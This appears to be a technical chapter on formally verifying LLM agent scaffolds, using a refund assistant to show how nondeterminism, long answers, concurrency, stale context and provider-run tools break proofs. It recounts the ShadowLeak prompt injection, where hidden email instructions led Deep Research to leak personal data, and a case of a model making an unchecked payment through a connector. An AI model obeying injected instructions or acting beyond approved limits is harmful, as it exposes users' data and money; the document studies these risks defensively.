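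The type condition held throughout because the fields were declared as free-form data and that is what they contained. Treating the whole response object as arbitrary would have included the dangerous values in the abstract program. But a verifier would have found the flaw only if the proof had also covered LangChain's storing and loading code. With that code in the trusted base, the proof would have succeeded despite the flaw.

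### Two answers to one prompt

When a scaffold calls the model more than once, a verifier can model the calls in two ways. It can havoc the answer afresh each time. Or it can treat the model as an unknown but fixed function F, so that every call with request r returns F(r). The CProver manual offers both and recommends the fixed function, which it calls uninterpreted, for code whose output depends only on its input. The two differ only if the scaffold sends the same request twice. Here is a version of the refund assistant that does:

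```
1  left := 1000 − spent
2  if allowed(call_model(ticket, left), left):
3      x := amount(call_model(ticket, left))
4      pay(x)
5      spent := spent + x
```

The function `allowed` returns true if the answer is Refund(x) with 0 < x ≤ min(100, left), and `amount` extracts x. Few programmers would write this deliberately, but it is easy to do by accident if the call is inside a helper function with a name like `proposal(ticket)`.

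The proof succeeds with the fixed function. Both requests consist of the same ticket and value of `left`, so both calls return the same answer, F(ticket, left). Line 2 established that the amount in that answer is at most `left`, and line 3 extracts the same amount.

If each call returns a fresh value, the verifier finds a violation. The first call returns Refund(60), which passes the test, and the second returns Refund(5000), which the scaffold pays. This can also happen in the real system, because most applications sample the model's answers at random.

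This randomness can remain even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most probable token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), by Horace He and Thinking Machines, reports a test on Qwen3-235B, an openly available model. They sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts of 1,000 tokens each. The most frequent text appeared 78 times, so two texts picked at random would match in fewer than 8% of cases. All the texts agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City".

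The texts differed because a server processes several users' requests together in batches. Computers round the results of additions, so the order in which they add numbers slightly affects the sum, and that order depends on the batch size. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so one user's answer depends on other people's requests. After the lab rewrote the affected operations so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 texts were identical. The change slowed generation from 26 to 42 seconds in a test that produced 1,000 short texts with a smaller model.

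Because the divergence comes late and an answer like Refund(60) is only a few tokens long, a tester who sends the refund assistant the same ticket a hundred times might get a hundred identical answers and conclude that the model is a function of its prompt. The proof requires this to be true every time, even when a customer has written the ticket to make two amounts almost equally likely. This assumption can also fail on a server with the rewritten operations, because updating a model changes its answers even at temperature zero, as Trail of Bits notes, and an update may happen between lines 2 and 3.

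A function of the whole history so far, like ω in the secrecy proof, covers these cases, and Moon and Varshney represent any real model this way. The second call in the example has a longer history than the first, so it may return something different even though the prompt is the same. The scaffold can easily be repaired by calling the model once, storing the answer in a variable, and then checking and using that variable.

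### Answers of any length

An arbitrary text has no maximum length, but the tool that searches for violations may impose one. A bounded model checker follows each loop for a limited number of iterations and represents each text with a limited number of characters. If the character limit is 64 and the checker finds no violation, it has ruled out violations only for answers of up to 64 characters.

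Suppose the scaffold checks the amount of a refund and stores it as text in a database, and a second program reads it from there and pays. The database column holds 64 characters, and the database silently cuts off the rest, as some do by default. The model answers with Refund(5000.000…0e-2), with sixty zeros after the decimal point. The "e-2" means "divided by 100", so the amount is 50 euros and passes the check. The column keeps only "5000." and 59 zeros, so the second program pays 5,000 euros. An answer of 64 characters or fewer can't cause this, because the amount inside it always fits into the column.

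A verifier that reasons about texts of any length, such as Dafny, avoids the limit. An easier fix is to have the scaffold reject every answer longer than 64 characters before it parses anything. T then consists of the texts the checker has examined, provided the checker also confirmed that no loop needs more iterations than it followed.

The provider's token limit is a poor substitute for such a test. A token can stand for one character or a dozen. When an answer is cut off, sample code in Anthropic's documentation asks the model to continue and joins up to three pieces, so the scaffold may process a text three times as long as the limit allows for one call. The visible answer may also be much shorter than the limit suggests, since OpenAI's limit includes the reasoning tokens that some models produce.

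Truncation can also change what an answer means. If a reply of "Refund(100)" stops after "Refund(10" and the parser tolerates a missing bracket, the customer gets 10 euros. The proof about the 1,000 euros covers this run if T is "any text", but not if T is "any complete object that fits the schema", because the last tool request in a truncated reply may be incomplete. Anthropic advises programmers to check the stop reason every time, but one of the short sample loops on the same page returns every reply that isn't a tool request as the final response. Anyone who copies only that loop will treat truncated answers as finished.

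Long or deeply nested answers can also exhaust the parser. Many parsers call themselves once for every opening bracket, and Trail of Bits notes that such deep recursion easily overflows the memory that Python reserves for it. A proof usually treats the parser as a mathematical function that always returns a result, so it leaves out these crashes. Suppose that the shop keeps `spent` in memory and that a supervising program restarts the assistant after a crash. An answer with 100,000 opening brackets crashes the parser, and after the restart `spent` is 0 again, although the shop may already have paid out 1,000 euros. The first step of the proof assumed that `paid` was also 0 at the start, which is now false. Each crash makes another 1,000 euros available. The shop should store `spent` on disk, and limit the length and nesting of an answer before parsing it. The schemas that Anthropic accepts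 can't be recursive, which limits the nesting, but the servers don't enforce a maximum length for texts. Long answers also take time and cost money, which matters if the property to be proved mentions either.

A long answer can affect later calls. Most scaffolds add each answer to the conversation and send the whole conversation with the next request. A model can process only a limited amount of text, its context window, so a conversation that grows too long has to be cut. Suppose the window holds 100,000 tokens, the scaffold drops the oldest text first, and the shop's instructions come at the beginning. Ten answers of 10,000 tokens each would push the instructions out, and the model would handle the next ticket without them.

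This doesn't affect the proof about the 1,000 euros, which never relied on the model following instructions. But it can falsify claims about what the scaffold sends, such as "every request contains the refund rules". A checker that only tries answers of up to 64 characters may never reach the code that drops old text, and would then wrongly confirm the claim. The scaffold can make the claim true for all answers by reserving room for the instructions and shortening only what comes after them.

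### Secrets and guessable values

An arbitrary value can also be too powerful. Suppose refunds above 100 euros need an employee's approval. For each such refund, the scaffold draws a random 128-bit token k and emails it to the employee, who approves the refund by sending k back. The scaffold looks for k in all incoming text, including the model's answers. The claim to prove is that no such refund goes out without the employee's approval.

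If the answer is an arbitrary text, it may contain k, so the abstract program violates the claim. The real model has practically no chance of producing k if it has never seen it. We can add this as an assumption after the havoc:

```
assume: answer does not contain k
```

The assumption removes behaviors from the abstract call, so the matching theorem alone no longer justifies the replacement. The justification also needs a calculation, which requires that k is uniformly random and that nothing the model sees depends on k. For a fixed function ω, which represents the model and its random draws, let q be the number of pieces of text that the scaffold compares with k.

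1. Until a comparison succeeds, the scaffold sends the same requests whatever the value of k.
2. The answers are therefore the same for every value of k, and so are the pieces of text that the scaffold compares.
3. Each piece equals k for at most one of the 2^128 equally likely values.
4. The probability that any of the q comparisons succeeds is at most q × 2^-128.

A single blind guess succeeds with probability 2^-128, or about 3 in 10^39, but one answer can contain many guesses. If k consists of 32 letters and digits and the scaffold searches the whole answer for it, an answer of 100,000 characters contains up to 99,969 guesses. This makes no practical difference for a 128-bit token, but an answer of that length could cover almost 10% of all six-digit codes.

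Step 1 is the most likely to fail. The scaffold's own code can be checked with the two-copy method from the secrecy proof, by running it with two different tokens and showing that the requests are equal. But the token can also reach the model indirectly. The employee may quote the email in a reply that the shop's system files as a new ticket, or an error message containing k may be added to the conversation. Cyata describes such a path in the LangChain flaw, where a secret from the environment could end up in the message history that the scaffold sends to the model.

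The same flaw shows that a model can use a secret without knowing it. The attacker's data contained only the name of an environment variable, and LangChain replaced the name with the value when it rebuilt the object. If our scaffold filled in placeholders the same way, an answer that refers to the token by name would satisfy the assumption, since it doesn't contain k, but the scaffold would still find k after the substitution. The assumption therefore has to apply to the text that the scaffold compares.

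A safer scaffold design makes this assumption unnecessary. The scaffold can ignore tokens in answers and accept approvals only through a channel that the model's output never enters, such as a page that requires the employee to log in. The claim then holds for every answer, including one that contains k.

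## State that changes while the call runs

A model call can last minutes, and other programs running in the meantime can break the frame condition. The same problem arose in program verification long before language models, because most programs call functions whose code isn't available to the verifier. Verifiers handle it in quite different ways.

### Functions without code

CBMC, the model checker for C programs in the CProver family, can write a body for any function that lacks one. According to *Automatically Generating Properties*, a chapter of the CProver manual last changed in November 2024, the default body changes nothing and returns an arbitrary value. For `call_model`, this gives us "havoc answer", including the unstated assumption that the call leaves `spent` unchanged. With the havoc option, the body also overwrites the function's parameters and the program's global variables,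 or only those whose names match a pattern. But if a function receives the first node of a linked list, the body overwrites the number in that node without following the pointer to the next one, so later nodes keep their old values in the proof.

Frama-C, a platform for analysing C programs, has tried to infer a function's write set from its prototype, the line that gives its name and parameter types. Baudin (2010) explained in *Jessie*, a message to the project's mailing list, that without this inference the function would count as changing everything, which is bad for some analyses, such as the one that computes the possible values of variables.

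Such guesses can go wrong, as a user called pherrmann reported in *bad default assigns generation* (2011). Frama-C had guessed that the function `copy` writes nothing, although its contract described a case in which it fills two cells of an array. The resulting contract implied that the array both changed and stayed the same. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the prover accepted `assert(0)`, which is always false, after the call. The developers fixed the error in a release that October.

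The contradiction at least made that mistake visible. The stand-in for a model call places no constraints on the answer, so a wrong write set causes no contradiction and the proof succeeds.

*Function Contracts for Bounded Model Checking of C Programs* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds contracts to ESBMC, another model checker for C. If the contract lists variables, the stand-in overwrites those. If the list is explicitly empty, it overwrites nothing. If there is no list, it overwrites every global variable that holds a simple value. So if a programmer forgets the list, ESBMC makes the cautious assumption, while CBMC's generated bodies make the incautious one. For an ordinary function, ESBMC also checks the list against the code by recording the values of unlisted variables on entry and comparing them on exit. Wang and colleagues state that this suffices only for sequential programs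 without signal handlers, since it misses temporary changes. The check also skips the heap and global pointers. A model call has no code to check, so its list is an assumption.

The closest precedent for a model call comes from CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness. That proof assumes that a system call may return any value of the right type. *SECOMP* (Thibault, Blanco and colleagues, 2024) found this adequate for `getchar`, which returns one character, but not for `read`, which stores bytes in a buffer and returns how many it stored. Two calls of `read` can return the same count and leave different bytes behind, whereas CompCert assumed that calls with the same arguments and result have the same effect on memory. The count also can't exceed the number of bytes requested, so some values of the type are impossible. *SECOMP* records the stored bytes in the trace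 next to the return value. It lets the bytes differ between calls with equal results, and limits both the bytes and the return value to what some environment could produce.

Client libraries for language models often work like `read`, storing their output in an object instead of returning it. Suppose `call_model` writes the text into an object called `reply` and returns only true or false. If the verifier makes the truth value arbitrary but leaves `reply` empty, as it was before the call, the parser never finds a refund, and the verifier wrongly concludes that the shop never pays anyone.

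If `spent` is a row in a database rather than a program variable, the verifier can analyze only the function that fetches it. If that function also has no body, every fetch returns a new arbitrary number. This has the same effect as an unrestricted `spent` in the write set, which makes the claim about the 1,000 euros unprovable. Somebody will then write a more precise stand-in for the fetch that keeps the row in a variable, `db_spent`, so that a fetch returns what the last write stored. The stand-in for the model call must then overwrite `db_spent`, which CBMC's default won't do.

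An overwritten variable usually needs a restriction as well. *Proof harnesses*, a guide to modelling a program's surroundings for CBMC, has a function that adds 1 to a global counter and returns its input plus the counter. The function should work however often it has run before, so the guide starts the counter at an arbitrary value. It then asserts that the result is at least the input plus 1, and presents this as sufficient. But if the counter starts at −5, the function turns an input of 10 into 6, and the assertion fails. The proof must also assume that the counter isn't negative, and somebody has to check that the rest of the program keeps it that way.

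### Two workers, one budget

Suppose the shop runs two copies of the refund assistant, A and B, which share the row `spent`. The shop has already paid out 950 euros. Each copy runs the six lines from the first section.

| Step | Worker A | Worker B | `spent` | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | line 1: `left` = 50 | | 950 | 950 |
| 2 | | line 1: `left` = 50 | 950 | 950 |
| 3 | line 2: the model answers Refund(40) | | 950 | 950 |
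| 4 | | line 2: the model answers Refund(40) | 950 | 950 |
| 5 | line 4: 40 ≤ min(100, 50), test passes | | 950 | 950 |
| 6 | | line 4: 40 ≤ min(100, 50), test passes | 950 | 950 |
| 7 | line 5: pays 40 | | 950 | 990 |
| 8 | line 6: adds 40 | | 990 | 990 |
| 9 | | line 5: pays 40 | 990 | 1,030 |
| 10 | | line 6: adds 40 | 1,030 | 1,030 |

Both models stayed within the limit in their prompts, so a better model wouldn't have helped. Running B's test after step 8 would have given the same result, because the test uses B's private copy of `left`, which still holds 50. Step 3 of the original proof falsely claims that left = 1000 − spent after the call. If line 6 adds 40 to the value of `spent` that B fetched in step 2 instead of the current one, the row ends at 990, and the next customer may get another 10 euros. The overspend can grow with the number of workers. If twenty of them read `spent`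 = 900 and each pays 100, the total reaches 2,900 euros.

*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* calls this kind of error stale generation, and its TLA+ model lets an agent write any value when it commits, much as havoc would. Security researchers speak of a gap between time of check and time of use. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found a possible gap in 56 of the 66 agent benchmark tasks it examined. It excluded tasks with only one tool call, so the share among all tasks is lower. Its defences included rewriting prompts, monitoring the state and fusing two tool calls into one. According to a survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), the combined defences reduced the share of executed runs with such a flaw from 12% to 8%, but a proof requires the share to be zero.

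The usual repair is to read `spent` again after the call, and to test and book the refund in one indivisible step:

```
1  left   := 1000 − spent
2  answer := call_model(ticket, left)
3  action := parse(answer)
4  atomically:
5      ok := action is Refund(x) and 0 < x ≤ min(100, 1000 − spent)
6      if ok:  spent := spent + x
7  if ok:  pay(x)
```

In the example, A books 40 euros, and B then finds only 10 left and pays nothing. Many databases can run lines 4 to 6 as a single statement that adds x only if the new total is at most 1,000 and returns whether it did.

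The program now books money before paying it, so "paid = spent" is no longer an invariant. We add another variable used only in the proof, `reserved`, which is the total that workers have booked but not yet paid. The invariant becomes "paid + reserved = spent, and spent ≤ 1000".

1. During the call, other programs may change all three variables, provided that they keep the invariant true. It therefore holds after line 2, although `left` may be wrong by then.
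2. Line 5 compares x with the current value of 1000 − spent. Line 6 adds x to `spent`, and in the proof also to `reserved`, so the invariant still holds.
3. Line 7 moves x from `reserved` to `paid`, and their sum stays the same.

It follows that paid ≤ 1000. We must also show that the database runs lines 4 to 6 without interruption and that every other writer keeps the invariant. Steps 2 and 3 show that a second copy of the same code keeps it, but an employee's refund form needs its own check. If a worker crashes between lines 6 and 7, the total stays within the limit, but a customer waits for money that the shop has already booked.

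The alternative is for each worker to lock the row before line 1 of the original program and release it after line 6. If every program that writes `spent` has to take the lock first, nothing else can change `spent` during the call. `spent` then drops out of the write set, and the original proof holds unchanged. This requires finding every program that writes `spent` and making sure the lock lasts as long as the call, which isn't certain if the lock can expire by itself. The shop also handles only one ticket at a time, so with forty-second calls it handles at most 90 tickets an hour, however many workers there are.

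In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the overhead of coordinating agents that share more than one row. They took ten tasks from two benchmarks, one about office work and one about repairing a cluster of servers, and built a second task to conflict with each. They ran every pair ten times under each method. A run passed if the result matched what the two agents would have produced one after the other, in either order. Without coordination, 13% of the runs passed. Since every pair was built to conflict, this doesn't measure how often agents conflict in ordinary use.

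Locks improved correctness sharply, but the agents read so much at the start that they deadlocked 0.81 times per run on average, and the pairs finished only 1.04 times as fast as in sequence. Letting both agents run and restarting whichever lost a conflict was 0.93 times as fast as running them in sequence and used 1.83 times as many tokens. The refund assistant avoids most of this overhead because it needs only one row, and line 5 tests whether enough money is left instead of whether the row has changed, so most changes by other workers cause no retry.

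CoAgent notifies an agent when another agent changes something it has read, and the model decides which parts of its work to redo. This was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents in sequence, but in five of a hundred runs the model misjudged the notice and the result was wrong. The guarantee of a correct result depends on the model judging correctly, which a proof for arbitrary answers can't assume. Because payments can't be undone, CoAgent refuses them until every agent earlier in the agreed order has finished.

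We can also keep the original six lines and put `spent` in the write set. If `spent` can change in any way during the call, the claim about the total fails, as before, and we can prove only the limit of 100 euros per refund. We can prove a weaker limit on the total if we know more about the other writers. Suppose that n workers run the six lines, each handles one ticket at a time, line 6 always adds to the current value, and nobody else writes the row. Then the total never exceeds 1000 + 100 × (n − 1) euros.

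1. Of all the tickets that have led to a payment so far, take the one whose worker executed line 1 last. Let s be the value of `spent` that it read. This ticket pays at most 1000 − s.
2. All the other paying tickets read `spent` earlier. If such a ticket had finished line 6 by then, s already includes its refund.
3. Each of the other n − 1 workers had at most one unfinished ticket at that moment, and it pays at most 100 euros.
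4. The total is therefore at most s + (1000 − s) + 100 × (n − 1).

With two workers, the shop can keep to its budget without a lock by writing 900 instead of 1000 in line 1. The shop may then leave 100 euros unspent, and whoever adds a third worker has to remember to lower the number again.

### Facts that survive the call

After the call returns, the scaffold may rely on a fact from before the call only if no other party could have made it false in the meantime. Verification researchers call such a fact stable. Formally, let G be the set of all changes (s, s′), from state s to state s′, that others may make while the scaffold waits. A fact p is stable if, for every change in G, p is true in s′ whenever it is true in s. By induction, a stable fact remains true after any number of these changes.

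If other workers only ever raise `spent`, then "spent ≥ 950" is stable, and so is "left ≥ 1000 − spent", which means that at most `left` euros remain. The test in line 4 relies on the reverse inequality, "left ≤ 1000 − spent", which any payment by another worker can make false. If the others could only lower `spent`, for example by booking refunds, the old value of `left` would be safe to use. An outdated `left` causes harm only when it is too high, so the proof depends on which changes are possible, not on how often they occur.

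A stable fact can guarantee less than it seems to. In the online shop of Drossopoulou and colleagues, the balance of the shop's account can't fall while the buyer's code runs. The shop notes the balance, asks the buyer to pay, rereads the balance, and sends the item if the balance has risen by exactly the price. Suppose the balance is 100, two items cost 30 each, and the buyer's payment routine orders the second item before paying for the first.

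In the inner order, the shop notes a balance of 100, receives 30, reads 130 and sends the item. Then the outer order resumes. The shop had noted 100 for that order too and now reads 130, so it sends the other item. The buyer has paid for one item and received two, although the balance never fell. Drossopoulou and colleagues claim only that the balance doesn't fall, which is true, but the code that sends the item also relies on the unstable assumption that any increase during the call belongs to the current order. A separate record of payments for each order would remove that assumption.

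Giving each agent its own objects to write doesn't ensure stability either, as Lyu and colleagues show with a run on a real cluster. Agent A had to find and repair all services that ran a faulty version of some software. Agent B had to create a trial copy of one of these services. A listed the services before the copy existed, and B read the version number before A had repaired the original. Both reported success, but the copy ran the faulty version. The agents never wrote to the same object, but each relied on a fact that the other's writes made false.

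An employee's approval is also a fact from before the call. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, study when a permission remains valid after the agent that holds it changes. After the user gives permission, the agent may store new memories, gain a tool, or move from testing code to publishing it. In their scheme, each permission has a ceiling on its effects, which the agent cannot raise, and a list of the kinds of change that do not invalidate it. Any other change suspends the permission, even if the next action would stay below the ceiling. The list serves as G. Their theorem that no effect exceeds the ceiling also assumes that an action's real effects stay within the effects it requested. That assumption can fail if somebody replaces the code behind a tool.

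### Old text in the prompt

The model also works from old copies. When an agent reads a file, the text stays in the conversation even if the file later changes. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) calls such a text stale if reading the same source again would return something different.

They tested the effect with 40 questions whose answers the agent had to find in a folder of documents. Before each run, they altered one or more sentences so that the documents supported a wrong answer. As soon as the agent had read an altered sentence, they restored the original. An answer counted as correct if it matched the restored documents. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 40.

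| Model | No alteration | Old text left in place | Notice that the file had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 20 | 26 |
| GLM 5.2 | 40 | 15 | 23 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 40 | 24 | 31 |

The notice helped mainly when the agent reread the file. After seeing the notice, GLM 5.2 was right in 17 of 18 cases when it reread the file and in 2 of 8 when it didn't. Liu and colleagues' system, Concord, corrects the old text in the conversation, or removes it and makes the agent reread the source. With Concord, all three models answered all 40 questions. The test is small and covers only local files. Concord detects only changes made through one editing tool, and it doesn't correct summaries or plans that the agent based on the old text.

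The proof about the 1,000 euros still holds as long as the scaffold's own test uses the current value of `spent`, but the model's answer may be out of date. In one experiment in *S-Bus* (2026), a system that coordinates agents through shared data, an agent reasoned from old text but supplied the current version number when it wrote, so its writes passed the version check.

In the same experiment, the corruption rate was unexpectedly higher when every agent had current text (40.6%) than when one agent's text was outdated (29.1%). All four agents were writing to the same piece of data, and the up-to-date ones kept proposing the same fix, while the outdated one worked on something else. The system isn't meant for this arrangement, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary use, but outdated information evidently isn't always the bigger problem.

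### What agent systems share across calls

State belongs in the write set if it can change during the call and either the scaffold reads it later or the property refers to it. State used only in the model's prompt can be left out, because the verification already treats the model's answer as arbitrary.

| State | Who can change it during the call | In the write set? |
|---|---|---|
| Files | users, other agents, background programs | yes, except files that only the waiting scaffold can write |
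| Database rows | every program with write access | yes, unless a lock covers the whole call |
| Long-term memory | other sessions of the same agent | if the scaffold's own code reads it |
| Memory of the scaffold's process | other threads, a model running in the process | whatever they can reach |
| Conversation stored by the provider | the call itself | yes, if the scaffold relies on its contents |
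| Container kept by the provider | code that the model runs | yes, if the scaffold uses its files |

People tend to forget about files that nobody meant to share. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) placed four agents in a simulated world with a scratch store that nobody had described as shared. The agents found and used each other's results within 20 steps. In 98 of the 100 worlds where a listing showed an agent another agent's entry, the agent went on to read it. The experiment shows that a cache or scratch folder with several writers belongs in the write set until somebody gives each agent its own, but it doesn't show that agents write entries in order to be read.

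The limit may be stored as a row in the database. Suppose a manager lowers the budget from 1,000 to 900 euros while a call is running and `spent` is 950. The claim "spent never exceeds the budget" is now false, even though nothing more has been spent. The shop needs a different claim, for example that no new booking takes the total above the current budget. The atomic step must then read the budget as well as `spent`.

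Long-term memory means notes that an agent keeps from one session to the next. If the scaffold only copies them into the prompt, the refund proof need not account for them. But if the scaffold's code looks up a note such as "this customer may get up to 500 euros", another session may rewrite the note during the call, possibly with text from a web page that an attacker controls. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) routes all access to memory through a small, fixed set of operations. It proves that, however the agent behaves at this interface, every argument of a sensitive tool is a value that the user typed or has confirmed for that tool.

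The proof assumes that stored entries never change, so facts about them are stable. But a confirmation doesn't expire and isn't tied to a task. If the user once confirmed an account number for the payment tool, the agent may use it again after the payee has closed the account. Systems without such rules do worse. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, reports that benchmarks show agents mishandling outdated and disputed memories but rarely test whether a system recovers after storing something wrong.

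When the model runs inside the scaffold's own process, its text is still only data. But the software that computes the text is usually written in C or C++, and a memory error there can overwrite any variable of the process, including `spent`. The simplest remedy is to run the model in a separate process. SECOMP offers another for C programs. Its compiler divides a program into compartments that can't touch each other's memory and exchange only simple values through declared calls, so an error in one compartment can't directly damage another's variables. The machine-checked proofs stop at assembly language, and the prototype that enforces the separation on actual hardware is unverified.

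If the scaffold draws its approval tokens from the same random number generator that the model uses to sample words, the model's random draws are no longer independent of the tokens. The calculation that a blind guess almost never succeeds assumes independence, so it no longer applies.

Some providers store the conversation, so the scaffold sends only an identifier and the newest message. Each call changes the stored conversation, because the provider appends the question and the answer. If two workers use the same identifier by mistake, they will mix two customers' conversations. In the secrecy proof with the discount code, the verifier must compare the whole stored conversation, not only what the scaffold sends, because an earlier message may contain the code.

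A provider may also keep a container, an isolated environment where the model's code runs and whose files remain between calls. This creates a race condition even in a scaffold with a single worker. Suppose the scaffold checks a list of refunds in the container, approves every amount, asks the model to write a covering letter, and then pays what the list says. While handling the letter request, the model can run code that rewrites the list, so the scaffold may pay amounts it never checked. The scaffold should copy the list into its own memory before checking it, and pay from the copy.

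## Tools the provider runs inside the call

Paying from a private copy protects the scaffold against changes to files in the provider's container. But code or another tool on the provider's side may make a payment or send a network request during the call. If the property refers to such events, the event condition fails, and using a private copy doesn't undo them.

### Who executes the tool

A model can only propose a tool call, as InfoQ (2026) notes in an article on OpenAI's agent tools, so it matters which program executes it. A scaffold can check the proposal before executing it, but if the provider's server executes the tool call, the effect occurs within the model call.

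Anthropic's *Tool reference* marks each of its tools as run by the server or by the client (the customer's program). Google's *Using Tools with Gemini API* makes the same distinction between built-in and custom tools, and OpenAI's *Using tools* covers both kinds.

| Provider | Tools that run on the provider's side | Tools that the customer's program runs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | web search, page fetching, code execution, connector to remote services | Bash, text editor, memory, computer use, browser use, custom tools |
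| Google | web search, maps, page reading, code execution, file search | computer use, custom functions |
| OpenAI | web search, file search, code execution, image generation, hosted shell, connections to remote services | custom functions, local shell, computer use |

The connections to remote services use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard through which a program called an MCP server offers tools to a model. The server may belong to a calendar service, a code repository or a payment company. The scaffold supplies the server's address and usually an access token, and the provider calls the tools.

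You can't always tell from a tool's name where it runs. OpenAI's shell tool can run commands in a container on OpenAI's servers or on the customer's own machine. Anthropic's Bash tool runs on the customer's side, but its code execution tool runs Bash commands on Anthropic's servers.

### One request, step by step

Suppose that the refund assistant's request enables web search.

1. The scaffold sends the request, which contains the ticket and the list of enabled tools.
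2. The model outputs a tool request, such as a search for the price of a kettle.
3. The provider's server runs the tool. **(external event)**
4. The server adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues. Steps 2 to 4 may repeat.
5. The model finishes, and the provider sends the response.
6. The scaffold resumes, parses the answer and runs its first check.

Google's documentation states that this whole process happens within one API call. OpenAI likewise describes a loop in which the model can use several tools within one request. According to OpenAI's *New tools and features in the Responses API* (2025), some of its models can call tools while still reasoning, so a tool may run before the first word of the answer.

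An external event can occur even when the model uses no tool. If a request names a remote MCP server, OpenAI's servers contact it to fetch its list of tools, unless the conversation already contains that list. OpenAI's *MCP servers* describes this as the first step, before any tool call.

When the scaffold runs a tool, the model's proposal to use it is part of the returned value. After the call ends, the scaffold checks the proposal, executes or refuses it, and sends the result in a new call. *Expanding Managed Agents in Gemini API* (Schmid and Cocirio, 2026) describes a Google interface that has both kinds of tool. Built-in tools run automatically on the server, whereas a custom function puts the interaction into the `requires_action` state until the customer's program responds. The proof for arbitrary answers covers custom functions, because a proposed payment is a returned value that line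 4 tests before line 5 pays.

A scaffold can sometimes observe the provider's loop while it runs. Anthropic's *Server tools* explains that the interface can stream the model's tool request to the scaffold piece by piece, followed by the complete result. The scaffold may therefore receive a search query before the search finishes, but the server doesn't wait for the scaffold to approve it.

When the model requests a server tool and a scaffold tool at the same time, Anthropic's interface delays the server tool. The response contains both requests, and the server runs its tool at the start of the next call, once the scaffold has sent back the result of its own tool. A scaffold can inspect the pending request and abandon the turn, but the only sign that the request is pending is that it has no matching result. A scaffold that checks only its own tools may return the output of a harmless command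 and thereby start a page fetch that it never examined. When a request to Google's interface combines both kinds of tool, the order of execution depends on the prompt and the model, so a proof can't assume that the scaffold's tool runs first.

### A payment during the call

Suppose `spent` is 960. The programmer has given the model a connector to the shop's payment service so that it can look up earlier payments, and has switched off approvals for the connector's tools, one of which makes payments. A customer then asks for 80 euros.

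| Step | What happens | `spent` | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | line 1: `left` = 40 | 960 | 960 |
| 2 | line 2: the scaffold sends the request | 960 | 960 |
| 3 | the model requests a payment of 80, and the provider has the payment service make it | 960 | 1,040 |
| 4 | the call returns Refund(80) | 960 | 1,040 |
| 5 | line 4: 80 > min(100, 40), so the scaffold refuses | 960 | 1,040 |

The scaffold worked correctly, and "spent ≤ 1000" is still true. A verifier that replaces line 2 with "havoc answer" will confirm it. But "paid = spent" is false, because `paid` is supposed to count every payment. In the proof, `paid` increases only at line 5, so the verifier also reports that the total paid is within the limit. The proof covers only the payments the scaffold makes, but the shop's bank account also depends on those the provider triggers.

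The error also affects later tickets. Since `left` is still 40 for the next customer, the scaffold may pay another 40 euros, which brings the total to 1,080. Rereading `spent` after the call fixed the program with two workers, but it doesn't help here because the connector never writes that row.

The model needn't be malicious for this to happen. It may use the payment tool because the ticket is a refund request and the tool's description mentions refunds, and then return Refund(80) to report what it has done, which the scaffold treats as a proposal. OpenAI's guide documents this kind of connection with an example request that connects a model to the payment company Stripe and tells it to create a payment link for 20 dollars. A link isn't yet a payment, and by default OpenAI asks the scaffold for approval before sharing data with a remote server. The refund assistant's programmer had to turn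 this default off, as several examples in the same guide do.

### The events a request allows

To widen the abstract call correctly, we need to know which external events may occur while the scaffold waits. This set, E₀, depends on what the request enables.

- Web search sends a query to a search service, and the model chooses the words.
- Page fetching sends a request to an address, and the address can itself carry data. Fetching a page can also change something. If the shop emails its employees links that approve a refund as soon as anybody opens them, and one of these links reaches the model's input, the model can approve the refund by fetching the page.
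- Code execution can cause whatever events the container's network access permits.
- File search looks through documents that the customer has uploaded, so it normally causes no event outside the provider's servers.
- A connection to a remote service allows every operation that the access token permits there. The operator of the MCP server can also do anything with the data it receives.

Enabling one tool may also enable another. Newer versions of Anthropic's web search and page fetching run code internally to filter the results, unless the programmer restricts them to direct calls. A proof that assumes only web search is enabled may therefore leave out code execution.

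A search for kettle prices can't affect the claim about the 1,000 euros. But if the claim is that no customer data leaves the shop and its provider, every search query and every fetched address belongs in E₀, because the model may have copied a customer's name into one of them.

### Data that left from the provider's cloud

In September 2025 the security company Radware published *ShadowLeak*, which describes an attack that used such a route. The target was Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that reads sources for several minutes and then writes a report. The user had given it access to a Gmail inbox and the web. Radware placed an email with hidden instructions in the inbox, and the user then asked for research on the day's emails. While working on the report, Deep Research sent an employee's name and address from another email to a server that stood in for the attacker's. The user neither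 approved this nor saw any sign of it.

The request came from OpenAI's own cloud. Tools that companies use to stop leaks, such as network filters and monitoring software on employees' computers, could not intercept it because the data never passed through the user's device at that point. The leak occurred in step 3 of the six steps above, so checking the finished report would have been too late.

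Radware reports that the final version of the attack succeeded every time in repeated tests, but doesn't say how many tests it ran. The company sells protection for agents, so it has an interest in the result. SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Targeted in Server-Side Data Theft Attack* gives the same account, based on Radware's findings. Radware notified OpenAI on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August and marked it resolved on 3 September. Radware confirmed to SecurityWeek that the attack no longer works. The demonstration used the researchers' test data, and neither report mentions real victims.

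ShadowLeak shows that a tool on the provider's side can send private data to a stranger before the customer receives anything to check. It concerned a finished ChatGPT product, where OpenAI chose the agent's tools and no customer scaffold ran between the user and the model. It therefore doesn't show that a request sent directly to the API would leak data in the same way, and a request without such tools has no step 3.

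### Keeping the tools out of the request

The simplest repair is to enable no provider-run tools. The refund assistant needs none, because the scaffold can look up earlier payments itself and put them in the prompt. E₀ is then empty again as far as tools are concerned, provided that two statements are true:

1. In every state from which the scaffold can reach line 2, the request enables no tool that the provider runs.
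2. The provider runs only the tools that the request enables.

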